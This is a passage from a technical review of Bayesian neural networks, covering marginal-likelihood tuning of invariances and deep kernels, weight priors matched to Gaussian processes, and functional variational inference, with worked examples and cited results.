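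Watanabe's criterion needs only one average, that of the ordinary log likelihood over samples from a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. The result contains the correct κ log n term and can be computed without knowing the true distribution. According to the formulas in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), it omits the log log n term, which is 2.2 for w₁w₂ and 10,000 observations.

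Lau and colleagues adapted this idea to trained networks. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes their method, which samples weights near the trained weights w* and uses a Gaussian term to keep the samples from drifting away. The estimate of the *local learning coefficient* is (n/log n) times the difference between the samples' average loss and the loss at w*. In the w₁w₂ example, with the weight prior in place of the Gaussian term, this formula gives 0.38 for 10,000 observations and 0.42 for a million, while the true value is 0.5. The multiplicity causes this error, which shrinks very slowly as the number of observations grows.

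Checking such estimates on real networks is difficult because few exact values are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites exact results for linear networks and derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth nonlinear units. Even a correct coefficient gives only the rate at which the marginal likelihood falls, so comparing two classifiers on 50,000 images also requires the terms that don't grow with n. The volume estimates in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* include those terms and need only a few samples, whereas estimators of the local learning coefficient need many passes through the data. But like the Laplace approximation, the volume estimates measure only the region around one trained network.

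## Learning symmetries and kernels by maximising the marginal likelihood

The methods in the previous section tuned prior precisions by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood, using only the training data. Researchers have used the same procedure to learn which rotations and shifts of an image leave its label unchanged, with good results. They have also used it to tune every weight of a network that feeds into a Gaussian process, where it can overfit more than ordinary training does.

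### Why training loss never favours a symmetry

A function is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output the same. The invariant functions a network can compute are a subset of all those it can compute, so the best fit among them is never better than the best fit overall. Minimising the training loss therefore gives no reason to adopt an invariance, even one that would improve predictions. In *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) minimised the training loss on randomly rotated MNIST digits, and the parameter for rotation stayed at zero. In a similar test in *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning*, Schwöbel, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021) found that the invariances collapsed from both starting points they tried.

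The marginal likelihood can favour an invariance because it is a product of predictive densities, one for each target given the earlier ones. For example, two images, one a rotated copy of the other, both have a target of 1. The function has prior variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. A prior that treats the images as unrelated gives each target a log density of −1.42, for a total of −2.84. A rotation-invariant prior also gives the first target −1.42, but it then predicts the second almost exactly, with a log density of 1.04, for a total of −0.38. Both models can fit the two targets perfectly, but the marginal likelihood is about 12 times as high for the invariant one. If the second target were −1, the invariant model's total would be about −100, so the marginal likelihood heavily penalises a false symmetry.

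van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, gave this argument for whole blocks of data. They illustrated it with a function that stays the same when its two inputs swap places. A Gaussian process without the symmetry fitted the training points slightly better, but the symmetric one predicted better and had the higher marginal likelihood.

### Learning the range of transformations

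Full invariance is often too strong. A classifier should ignore a small tilt, but if it ignores every rotation it can't tell a 6 from a 9. van der Wilk and colleagues therefore learn how far the invariance should extend. They start with a Gaussian process g and define f(x) as the average of g over randomly transformed copies of x. The new function is also a Gaussian process, with kernel

k_f(x, x′) = average of k_g(x_a, x′_b) over transformed copies x_a of x and x′_b of x′.

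When the kernel is averaged over transformed copies of the images, two images with many similar copies have strongly correlated outputs. Each transformation combines shifts, rotation, scaling and shear, and is described by six numbers, each drawn uniformly between a lower and an upper limit. These limits are hyperparameters, and their gradients are computed through the sampled images. The averaged kernel has no closed form, so van der Wilk and colleagues use samples to estimate a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, and maximise that bound.

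In a test on odd and even digits rotated by up to 90 degrees, the method recovered roughly that angle. When the true limit was 180 degrees, the estimate was too low. On ordinary MNIST, learning all six ranges reduced the test error from 2.15% to 1.35%, while learning rotation alone gave 2.08%. On fully rotated digits, models with the rotation range fixed in advance predicted better than models that learned it. The lower bound was still higher for the fixed models, so the problem was the optimiser rather than the bound.

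The 2022 paper on invariance learning extends the earlier Laplace method of Immer and colleagues from learning prior precisions to learning invariances. Each of the six elementary transformations has a range η_i and a generator matrix G_i. For each copy of an image, the method draws six numbers ε_i uniformly between −1 and 1 and applies the matrix exponential of Σ ε_i η_i G_i. When every η_i is 0, the image is unchanged. The method averages the network's outputs over 20 to 31 copies in both training and testing. This makes the transformations part of the model, whereas ordinary data augmentation averages log likelihoods, which made Bayes' rule hard to apply in the discussion of cold posteriors.

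In the Laplace approximation, the reward for invariance comes from the curvature penalty. Suppose there are two training images, a single output, and a noise variance and prior precision of 1. If J₁ and J₂ are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the two images, and φ is the angle between them, the penalty is

½ log(1 + ‖J₁‖² + ‖J₂‖² + (1 − cos²φ) ‖J₁‖² ‖J₂‖²).

If the gradients at two images each have squared length 99, the complexity penalty is 4.6 when they are perpendicular and 2.6 when they are parallel. An invariant network has the same gradient at an image and at its rotated copy, so the two images determine one direction in weight space instead of two, and the penalty is smaller.

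Differentiating this penalty is difficult because a change in η changes the gradients at every training image, and storing the whole computation would take terabytes of memory. Immer and colleagues use the identity ∂ log det H/∂η = tr(H⁻¹ ∂H/∂η). They compute H⁻¹ in one pass through the data, then add up the derivative in small batches in a second pass.

These are the results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and altered versions of it:

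| Version of CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, no invariance | Test accuracy, learned invariance | Log marginal likelihood, no invariance | Log marginal likelihood, learned invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 84.2% | −46,100 | −30,200 |
| Fully rotated | 54.2% | 79.5% | −80,900 | −43,100 |
| Translated | 69.7% | 79.2% | −56,200 | −35,400 |
| Scaled | 66.1% | 76.0% | −62,000 | −40,200 |

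A larger network, a Wide ResNet, improved from 85.2% to 92.0% on the original images. Augerino, an earlier method that adds a bonus for larger ranges to the training loss, reached 87.7%. Its bonus depends on how the range is parameterised. When Immer and colleagues replaced η by 1/η, Augerino learned the wrong amount of rotation, while maximising the marginal likelihood still gave the right amount. None of these image comparisons includes the flips and crops that practitioners usually choose by hand, so they measure the gain over no augmentation.

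In the same experiments, halving the width of a residual network without invariance raised its estimated marginal likelihood on all four altered versions of CIFAR-10 but lowered its accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The estimate was reliable for comparing invariances within one architecture but not for comparing widths.

The quality of the approximation also mattered more for learning invariances than for learning prior precisions. On 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images rotated by up to 90 degrees, the Kronecker-factored curvature recovered the rotation, but the diagonal empirical Fisher matrix led to the wrong invariances. On scaled CIFAR-10 images, the method sometimes learned shifts instead of scaling. Immer and colleagues suspect this happened because the method draws horizontal and vertical scaling independently, while the images had been scaled equally in both directions.

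### Thousands of weights as kernel hyperparameters

Most Gaussian process kernels compare inputs by a fixed notion of distance, which works poorly for images. *Deep kernel learning* first passes each input through a neural network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the result:

k(x, x′) = s · exp(−½ Σ_d (g_d(x) − g_d(x′))² / ℓ_d²).

Here s is the output scale and ℓ_d is the length-scale of feature d, which sets how far apart two feature values must be before the outputs become nearly independent. The weights of g are kernel hyperparameters, and training chooses them by maximising the marginal likelihood. Andrew Wilson's group, which named the method in 2016, argued that the marginal likelihood would calibrate the model's complexity automatically.

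Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested this on 200 points with a single input variable, using a network with 5,352 weights and biases. The fitted curve was jagged and very inaccurate outside the training data. The same network trained in the ordinary way overfitted less, and a plain Gaussian process gave a smooth, accurate fit.

Their explanation starts with the output scale. Write the covariance matrix of the N targets y, including noise, as sA, so that A holds the correlations plus the ratio of noise variance to output scale on the diagonal. Up to a constant,

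log p(y) = −(N/2) log s − ½ log det A − yᵀA⁻¹y / (2s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀA⁻¹y / N. The last term, which measures the fit, then equals −N/2 for any kernel. In the experiment with 200 points, it settled near −100 from every starting point. With s at its optimum, the marginal likelihoods of two kernels can therefore differ only through the complexity penalty, ½ log det(sA). Ober and colleagues argue that s cannot shrink much without harming the fit, so training mainly shrinks det A, which it can do by making all the training points highly correlated. In their experiment, the correlations were close to 1 across the whole range of inputs.

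### Whether correlation alone raises the score

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that this argument would apply to almost any kernel. An ordinary Gaussian process could also shrink det A by choosing an enormous length-scale, and in practice it doesn't. The reason is that the best s depends on the kernel. Substituting it into the formula leaves

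−½ log det A − (N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / N) + constant,

and the second term is again a measure of fit.

Both sides have the algebra right, and a small example shows how their claims are compatible. Suppose there are 100 targets, half +1 and half −1. The table uses this formula to compare four kernels.

| Correlation within a class | Correlation between classes | Noise variance relative to output scale | Log marginal likelihood, relative to independent points |
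|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 417 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 415 |

Correlating all the points equally, as an enormous length-scale does, gains 225.7 from the determinant but loses 230.3 from the fit, which supports Wilson and colleagues. But a flexible network can map every +1 example to one point in feature space and every −1 example to another, as in the last two rows. If the two points are close together, all the correlations are near 1, as Ober and colleagues observed, and the score is still more than 400 higher. Each further tenfold reduction in the noise adds 113, without limit.

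The inputs don't appear in this calculation, so the marginal likelihood would be just as high if the labels were coin flips, provided the network had enough weights to memorise them. The model would then predict new labels very confidently but no better than chance. An ordinary kernel can't memorise labels this way because its hyperparameters don't let it regroup the inputs by label.

### Deep kernels on real data

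Ober and colleagues compared three models on five regression data sets. Each cell of the table gives the log marginal likelihood per training point (or a lower bound on it), followed by the log likelihood per test point.

| Data set | Plain Gaussian process | Deep kernel, all data at every step | Deep kernel, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −1.66; −0.33 | 2.47; −67.55 | 0.47; −1.12 |
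| Energy | −0.07; 0.15 | 3.01; −2.63 | 1.21; 1.22 |
| Power | 0.01; 0.07 | 0.57; −0.02 | 0.25; 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.06; −1.00 | −0.32; −1.86 | −0.35; −1.29 |
| Kin40K | 0.14; 0.33 | 1.41; 1.33 | 2.62; 1.73 |

On Boston and Protein, the marginal likelihood ranked the three models in the reverse order of their test performance. On Energy, Power and Protein, the deep kernel trained on all the data at every step had a lower test likelihood than the same network trained without a Gaussian process.

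Small batches helped on every data set. Ober and colleagues conclude that when deep kernels succeed, it is because the noise from small batches stops the optimiser from reaching the highest marginal likelihood. They found the same when predicting people's ages from photographs. Doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the bound on the marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 per image but lowered the test log likelihood from −4.74 to −10.43. The average error improved slightly, so the drop in test log likelihood came mostly from overconfidence.

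Averaging over the network's weights instead of optimising them removed the overfitting on the 200-point problem. For larger networks, Ober and colleagues sampled the weights approximately, using a noisy version of SGD. On the age task, the test log likelihood was 0.42 with the Gaussian process and 0.39 for a sampled network without one, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging over the weights.

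### Underfitting and the conditional score

Maximising the marginal likelihood can also produce functions that are too smooth. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4, then estimated the length-scale by maximising the marginal likelihood. The estimates were consistently too long, especially with fewer than 20 points. This is plausibly because each data set is a single draw from the prior. If the whole covariance matrix were free, the marginal likelihood would be highest at yyᵀ, where y is the vector of observed values, and all the values would be perfectly correlated or anticorrelated. A longer length-scale moves the matrix towards that extreme, and with so few points the loss of fit is too small to prevent this.

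The penalty on wide priors can cause a second kind of underfitting. If the best weights are large but some smaller weights fit moderately well, the marginal likelihood may be higher for a narrow prior that excludes the best weights, at least while data are scarce.

The conditional marginal likelihood suits this second problem because it omits the early predictions, which a wide prior hurts most. Lotfi and colleagues used it to tune deep kernels, which predicted considerably better than those trained with the ordinary marginal likelihood, with the largest gains on small data sets. But it can't prevent memorisation, as explained in the section on MacKay for a network used as a mean function. In the example with 100 labels, the tuned kernel predicts the last 50 labels almost perfectly from the first 50, so the conditional score also grows without limit.

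### How much the optimised quantities can encode

Invariance learning optimises six ranges and averages, at least approximately, over the network's weights. By the earlier estimate of about 3 to 6 per tuned precision, proper Occam factors for six ranges would lower the log marginal likelihood by at most about 36, while the learned invariances raised it by 15,900 on the original CIFAR-10 images. The ranges also apply identically to every image, so they can't encode individual labels. Deep kernel learning optimises thousands of weights or more, which can encode the training labels, so that the function prior concentrates on functions that fit them.

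Wilson and colleagues cite variational autoencoders as a counterexample to worries about large numbers of parameters. These generative models train a decoder network, often with millions of weights, by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. But each training example is a separate draw from the model, so one decoder has to fit thousands of draws. A regression data set is a single draw of one function, and a flexible kernel can adapt to that draw alone. The number of optimised quantities therefore matters relative to the number of independent draws.

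Immer and colleagues suggest that a neural network could eventually describe the distribution of transformations. This would bring the risk back, because such a network could treat each training image differently.

Deep kernels are still widely used. Wilson and colleagues' 2025 survey of applications includes the design of biological sequences, health records and the prediction of poverty from satellite images. They recommend matching the training method to the problem, and one option they give is to train the network in the ordinary way, freeze it, and tune only the kernel on top. With the larger batches, Ober and colleagues found that freezing the network gave better test likelihoods than continuing to train it, on both faces and CIFAR-10. When the network is frozen, maximising the marginal likelihood sets only a few quantities, as in an ordinary Gaussian process.

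## Choosing weight priors to match a target distribution over functions

The methods in the last two sections tuned their priors or kernels by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood on the training labels. Another approach is to choose a distribution over functions whose properties are easy to understand, then search for a weight prior that implies a distribution close to it, without using the labels. The search finishes before training begins, and existing samplers and approximations still work because the network still has a prior on its weights.

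### Matching a network to a Gaussian process

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, used Gaussian processes with the kernel

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²)

as targets. The amplitude α sets the typical size of the function's values, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly they change with the input. In most experiments α and ℓ were themselves random, so the target was a mixture of Gaussian processes. For their regression networks, the search went as follows:

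1. Pick 100 input points, 70 from the training inputs and 30 at random from the input domain.
2. Draw 128 functions from the target and 128 from the network, using weights sampled from its current prior. Record every function's values at the 100 points.
3. Train a second network, the *critic*, to separate the two groups. It turns the 100 values of a function into one number, and its training increases the gap between the groups' average numbers. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
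4. After 200 updates of the critic, change the parameters of the weight prior slightly to shrink the gap.
5. Repeat with new points until the gap stops shrinking.

The largest gap that a critic with slope at most 1 can reach is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. At a single input, if the network's output and the target are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviations a and b, the best critic is |f| and the distance is about 0.8|a − b|. If the network's standard deviation is 5 and the target's is 1, the distance is 3.2, and dividing the output weights by 5 reduces it to zero. With 100 points, the critic can also detect differences in the correlations between points.

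In 2017, Flam-Shepherd and colleagues tried to minimise the KL divergence from the network's prior over functions to the target. This divergence is the cross-entropy minus the network's entropy. The cross-entropy is easy to estimate because the target's density is known, but the entropy is hard to estimate because nobody can evaluate the density of the network's functions. According to Tran and colleagues, the 2017 method essentially minimised the cross-entropy and stopped early. The single-input example shows why it had to stop. With b = 1, the cross-entropy is a²/2 plus a constant, which is smallest at a = 0, where every draw is 0. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, KL-based matching improved the prior for a few steps and then made it worse, even with a special estimator for the entropy's gradient, while Wasserstein matching kept improving it.

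### Results on regression and image data

Tran and colleagues compared three families of weight prior. The first is Gaussian, with one variance for each layer's weights and one for its biases. The second is hierarchical and draws each of these variances from an inverse-gamma distribution, whose two parameters are adjusted to match the target. The third passes Gaussian draws through a series of invertible transformations, called a normalising flow. The flow prior matched the target closely in a one-dimensional test, but the number of parameters to tune grows with the number of weights, so they used it only for small regression networks.

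They sampled the posteriors with a noisy gradient method. These are the test errors (root mean squared) on the Protein regression data, for networks of tanh units:

| Prior | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian, variance 1 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 4.53 |
| Matched Gaussian | 3.92 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.59 |
| Fixed hierarchical | 3.97 | 3.71 | 3.98 | 4.15 |
| Matched hierarchical | 3.93 | 3.64 | 3.77 | 3.98 |

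Tuning the Gaussian prior to match the target distribution helped a lot in shallow networks but not at all with eight hidden layers. This fits the earlier example of a chain of linear units, where changing the width of the weight prior rescaled the slopes without changing the shape of their distribution.

On CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, the test accuracies were:

| Prior | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | PreResNet-20 |
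|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.65% | 81.47% | 85.34% |
| Fixed Gaussian, cold posterior | 74.08% | 82.25% | 87.70% |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.15% | 83.34% | 86.86% |
| Fixed hierarchical | 75.22% | 86.03% | 87.26% |
| Matched hierarchical | 76.51% | 87.03% | 88.20% |

On PreResNet-20, a close relative of the network in which Wenzel and colleagues found the cold posterior effect, the matched Gaussian prior recovered about two thirds of the benefit of cooling. The matched hierarchical prior did better at T = 1 than the fixed Gaussian prior with cooling. This is good evidence that the prior contributes to the effect. But the comparison includes cooling only for the fixed Gaussian prior, so it doesn't establish whether T = 1 is the best temperature for a matched prior.

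Much of the improvement comes from the hierarchy rather than the matching. On VGG16, switching from the fixed Gaussian to the fixed hierarchical prior added 4.6 percentage points, and matching added another 1.0. A hierarchical prior lets the data influence each layer's variance, much as MacKay's separate precisions did, but it averages over the variances instead of choosing the best values.

Tran and colleagues also tested a prior tuned by marginal likelihood, using the Laplace method of Immer and colleagues with the same variances per layer. On CIFAR-10, samples from the posterior under this prior predicted worse than samples under the fixed Gaussian prior. They explain that the tuning had fitted the prior to the Laplace approximation. This agrees with the earlier argument that in plain ReLU networks, any gain from tuning the layers separately must come from the approximation.

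For a network with one hidden layer and four prior variances to set, cross-validation found slightly better variances than matching did. However, it took 6,561 training runs and nearly three months of processor time, whereas matching can run on a laptop.

They describe their prior as chosen without any data. The prior doesn't use the labels, but most of the matching points are training inputs, and someone still has to choose the target distribution. They chose length-scales with a median of 512 for CIFAR-10 and of √(2D) for regression with D inputs, and they call the choice of a Gaussian process "essentially heuristic".

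### Functions that independent weights can't produce

Matching can only find the best prior within its family, and for many targets no member of the family is close. With independent, zero-mean weights, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs is σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)], as in the kernel recursion for wide networks. A ReLU unit's output φ is never negative, so this covariance can't be negative for any choice of variances. These priors therefore can't match a target in which high summer values go with low winter values.

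The variance also fails to match the kernel above, which gives the same variance at every input. In a network with one input x, one hidden layer of ReLU units, and hidden weights and biases of variance 1, the output's variance is proportional to 1 + x², so its standard deviation is about ten times larger at x = 10 than at x = 0.

Changing the activation φ changes the kernel directly. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, adjust φ together with the variances of the weights. Their φ is itself a tiny network with one input, five hidden units and one output, and every unit of a single wide hidden layer uses the same φ. They also avoid the critic. A wide network's outputs are nearly Gaussian, and the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ has a closed form:

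‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

For the single-input example, this is (a − b)². Learning φ alone generally gave a poor match, but learning φ and the variances together gave a much better match than learning the variances alone.

The workshop paper also states that the method equals or beats Tran and colleagues' on both priors and posteriors, but its own numbers support this only for the priors. In a one-dimensional regression where the target Gaussian process gives the correct answer, the Wasserstein distances from it were:

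| Method | Distance between priors | Distance between posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Matched Gaussian, three layers | 7.49 | 6.59 |
| Matched hierarchical, three layers | 8.14 | 5.61 |
| Normalising flow, three layers | 7.76 | 6.81 |
| Learned activation, one hidden layer | 7.02 | 10.76 |

The closest prior led to the most distant posterior. The sampler may be partly responsible, but a small Wasserstein distance between priors also doesn't guarantee similar posteriors. For example, suppose the target prior gives a function value f a standard normal distribution, and a second prior is the same distribution truncated at ±3. The distance between them is less than 0.01. After an observation of 4, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the target's posterior mean is 3.96, while the truncated prior's is just below 3. The truncated prior's log marginal likelihood is also lower by about 50. Matching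 compares typical draws, but the posterior and the marginal likelihood depend on functions near the data, which may be rare under the prior.

### Away from the matching points

Matching also does not control the function prior at inputs far from the points it uses. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that a matched network can be overconfident or too uncertain there. A tanh network, for example, flattens out far from zero because its units saturate, so its values at x = 100 and x = 200 are strongly correlated even if they are uncorrelated under the target. This is a serious limitation, since a main reason for wanting a good function prior is to get sensible uncertainty where there are no data. Tran and colleagues suggest including the region of the test inputs when it is known, but for images they matched at only 32 training images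 at a time.

Sendera and colleagues address the problem with periodic activations, built from five sines and five cosines with learned frequencies and amplitudes. If the biases spread the phase b evenly over a cycle, the average of cos(ax + b)cos(ax′ + b) is ½cos(a(x − x′)), which depends only on the distance between the inputs. The prior then behaves the same way across the input space, although the kernel may still be wrong at distances the matching didn't cover.

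They also train a network that converts the target's hyperparameters, such as its length-scale, into weight variances and an activation. The user can then tune the length-scale by marginal likelihood without repeating the matching. This tunes only a few quantities on the labels, so there is much less risk of the memorisation that affects deep kernels.

### Correlated weights

A prior can also make the weights dependent. For the line f(x) = a + bx with independent a and b, f(x) has the same variance at x = 1 and x = −1. If we are certain about f(1) but uncertain about f(−1), the prior must make a and b negatively correlated.

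Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024), in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, looked for correlations between weights in networks with 7,801 parameters. They drew 100 functions from each of four Gaussian process priors and trained one network to reproduce each function. The 100 networks for each prior started from nearly the same weights. Swapping hidden units changes a network's weights but not its function, so without a shared starting point, similar functions could have had unrelated weights, and no correlations would have been visible.

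The trained weights had heavy tails, different variances in different layers, and correlations. Ghorbanian and colleagues then sampled new weights from simplified distributions and plotted the resulting functions. For a prior that was much more certain at some inputs than at others, independent Gaussian weights with the same means and variances as the trained weights recovered the average trend but not the uncertainty. Independent heavy-tailed weights gave very similar results. A Gaussian with the measured correlations recovered both the trend and the uncertainty, though imperfectly. The evidence is a set of plots for four priors with one input. The plots show how well the sampled weights reproduce prior functions, so they don't contradict the finding that heavy-tailed priors gave better predictions in fully connected networks.

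The correlations are estimated from 100 networks, so the covariance matrix has non-zero variance in at most 99 directions. The fitted Gaussian therefore rules out any movement in the other 7,702. But the training penalty derived from it uses a generalised inverse, which doesn't restrict movement in those directions.

*Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights* (Karaletsos and Bui, 2020) builds correlations between weights into the model. Each unit has a short random vector, and the weight between two units is a function of their vectors. That function has a Gaussian process prior, so units with similar vectors have similar weights. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them but only 200 vectors. In another version, the weights also depend on the input through a second kernel, and making that kernel periodic gives periodic functions.

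### Weight priors from a kernel's eigenfunctions

*Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2026) derives a weight prior directly from the target kernel, with no matching step. By Mercer's theorem, a continuous kernel on a bounded domain can be written as k(s, t) = Σ λ_n φ_n(s) φ_n(t), where the eigenfunctions φ_n are fixed orthogonal functions and the λ_n shrink towards zero. A draw from the Gaussian process with this kernel is a sum Σ c_n φ_n whose coefficients c_n are independent Gaussians with variances λ_n. For Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, φ_n(t) is √2 sin((n − ½)πt) and λ_n is 1/((n − ½)²π²).

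A network's function also has such coefficients, c_n(w) = ∫ f_w(t) φ_n(t) dt, and Alberts and Bilionis set

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σ c_n(w)²/λ_n).

The sampler estimates the sum at each step from a few random eigenfunctions and input points. It needs a separate batch of points for each factor of c_n², because squaring one noisy estimate would add its variance to the expected value.

For Brownian motion, 20 eigenfunctions cover 99% of the variance, but with that many the sampled networks were visibly too smooth. With 1,000 eigenfunctions and 1,000 hidden units, the distribution at individual times closely matched that of Brownian motion, except near t = 0. Alberts and Bilionis report a maximum covariance error of about 0.43 where the true value is 1, but call it less than 5%, so 0.43 is probably a misprint for 0.043.

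The formula also has a more basic problem, which matters for the marginal likelihood, because it gives equal density to all weight settings that compute the same function, however large the weights are. In the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, a density proportional to exp(−(w₁w₂)²/2) integrates to √(2π)/|w₁| over w₂, and integrating that over w₁ gives infinity. The same happens in the paper's networks, since a sigmoid unit can have a very negative bias and a correspondingly huge output weight. Truncating the sum over eigenfunctions makes the problem worse. In one example with 100 eigenfunctions and 1,500 hidden units, the prior leaves at least 1,400 directions of the output weights unrestricted for given hidden weights.

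A density with an infinite integral is not a probability distribution, so the marginal likelihood is undefined. The samples can still look right after a finite run, but they depend partly on where the sampler starts and how long it runs. Multiplying the density by a broad Gaussian over the weights would fix this, but it would also change the function prior. Alberts and Bilionis treat the density as proper and keep the kernel's hyperparameters fixed. They propose a way to tune the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood, but it requires a finite normalising constant, which this density lacks.

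The method's strength is that a user can design a prior by choosing the waves. In a test on four years of atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, the prior combined sines and cosines of roughly the data's period with a rising trend, and the network continued the cycle for two more years. The comparison network with independent Gaussian weights did not continue the cycle, but it also had a different architecture and no built-in trend or period.

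### Priors learned from other data

The target can also come from experience with similar problems. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, train a network on simulated Gaussian process draws, freeze it, and add a trainable part that fits the real data. In simulations, different frozen networks gave similar scores when test points were scored separately, but the pre-trained one was best when they were scored jointly, as in the marginal likelihood. In a drug-screening test, the pre-trained network needed about a fifth as many rounds as a greedy baseline to reach a compound as potent as the baseline's best. However, a fitted Gaussian process had supplied the labels for about 33,000 of the 46,000 compounds, and such labels suit this kind of prior.

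In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2022) build a prior from real data. They train a network on a large source task, fit a Gaussian to the weights around the solution, widen it, and use it as the prior for a new task. They report better predictions from fewer labelled examples than with an uninformative prior. The method resembles the conditional marginal likelihood, except that the earlier data come from a different task.

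Meta-learning a prior means choosing its parameters to maximise the total log marginal likelihood over a collection of related data sets. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) does this for network weights, using a second network to produce an approximate posterior for each data set. Each data set is a separate draw from the prior, so with enough of them this is much safer than tuning a prior on a single data set. The PAC-Bayes guarantee also still applies to a new task, because the prior was fixed before that task's data arrived.

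A prior fitted to earlier tasks is risky because the new task may differ from them. Suppose each task is to estimate a mean from observations with noise of variance 1, and two earlier tasks had means of 1.9 and 2.1. The best-fitting Gaussian prior has mean 2 and variance 0.01. For a new task with five observations, the table compares this prior with a widened version of it and with a broad prior. The log marginal likelihoods assume that the average of the observations equals the true mean exactly.

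| Prior | Squared error, true mean 2 | Squared error, true mean 0 | Log marginal likelihood relative to the broad prior, true mean 2 | The same, true mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: mean 2, variance 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3.6 | 3.1 | −6.4 |
| Widened: mean 2, variance 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Broad: mean 0, variance 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

If the new task resembles the old ones, the learned prior gives an almost exact estimate after five observations. If it doesn't, the squared error is 18 times that of the broad prior, and even 100 observations would move the estimate only halfway from 2 to 0. Widening the learned prior avoids most of the extra error on a dissimilar task, but it also gives up most of the improvement on a similar one.

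The marginal likelihood can show from the training data alone that a learned prior transfers badly. When the true mean is 0, the marginal likelihood of five observations is about 600 times higher under the broad prior than under the learned one. It is less reliable for smaller differences. In the same case, it is slightly higher under the widened prior than under the broad one, although the broad prior predicts better.

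## Putting the prior on functions directly

Matching can bring a weight prior only as close to its target as the prior's family allows. Other methods replace the weight prior with a prior over functions, usually a Gaussian process, and use the network only to represent the approximate posterior. The marginal likelihood then depends only on the function prior and the likelihood, so a wider or deeper network may approximate the posterior better but does not change log p(D).

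### Functional variational inference

Variational inference chooses an approximate posterior q by maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, wrote this bound for functions:

log p(D) ≥ (average of log p(D | f) over q) − KL(q(f), p(f)).

Here p(f) is the chosen prior. In the experiments, q was defined by a network with an independent Gaussian over each weight, so each draw of the weights gives a function.

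A function has infinitely many values, so a distribution over functions has no ordinary density to put into the KL divergence. Sun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the KL divergence between their distributions of function values at those inputs. Each training step uses one finite set of inputs, called *measurement points*.

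Searching for the points with the largest divergence, an approach based on the theorem, generalised poorly. Those points tend to lie near the training data, where the posterior differs most from the prior, so the network isn't trained to follow the prior elsewhere. Sun and colleagues instead combined training inputs with random points from the region where they wanted predictions.

If the measurement points include every training input, the objective is a lower bound on log p(D). If some inputs are left out, the network can fit their targets with little penalty, and the objective may exceed log p(D). Large data sets require small batches, so Sun and colleagues gave the KL term extra weight, which makes the objective a bound on the marginal likelihood of the batch alone. With 1,000 training points and batches of 20, the KL term counts 50 times as much as in the full bound.

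In one test, they trained a network on 20 noisy points from the wave 2 sin(4x). Under a Gaussian process prior with a periodic kernel, the network continued the wave beyond the data, much as the exact Gaussian process did. Its ReLU units are not periodic, so the prior must have supplied the pattern. The method also beat mean-field inference over the weights on four of five small regression data sets, but did worse on the fifth, the wine quality data.

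A set of decision problems tested the claim that network size should not matter. At each step, the program chose an action and learned from the reward. On a scale where random choice has a loss of 100, mean-field inference over weights had an average loss of 52.7 with 50 hidden units and 66.2 with 500. The functional method had losses of 41.9 and 41.3, respectively.

The Gaussian process priors in the regression tests depended on the training labels, because Sun and colleagues first set the kernel's hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood on the training data or subsets of it.

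### Why the bound is tighter over functions

For a prior that comes from weights in the same network, we can calculate exactly how much the bound improves. The weights determine the function, so q(w) = q(f) q(w | f), and the prior factors in the same way. Taking the log ratio and averaging over q gives

KL(q(w), p(w)) = KL(q(f), p(f)) + average over q of KL(q(w | f), p(w | f)).

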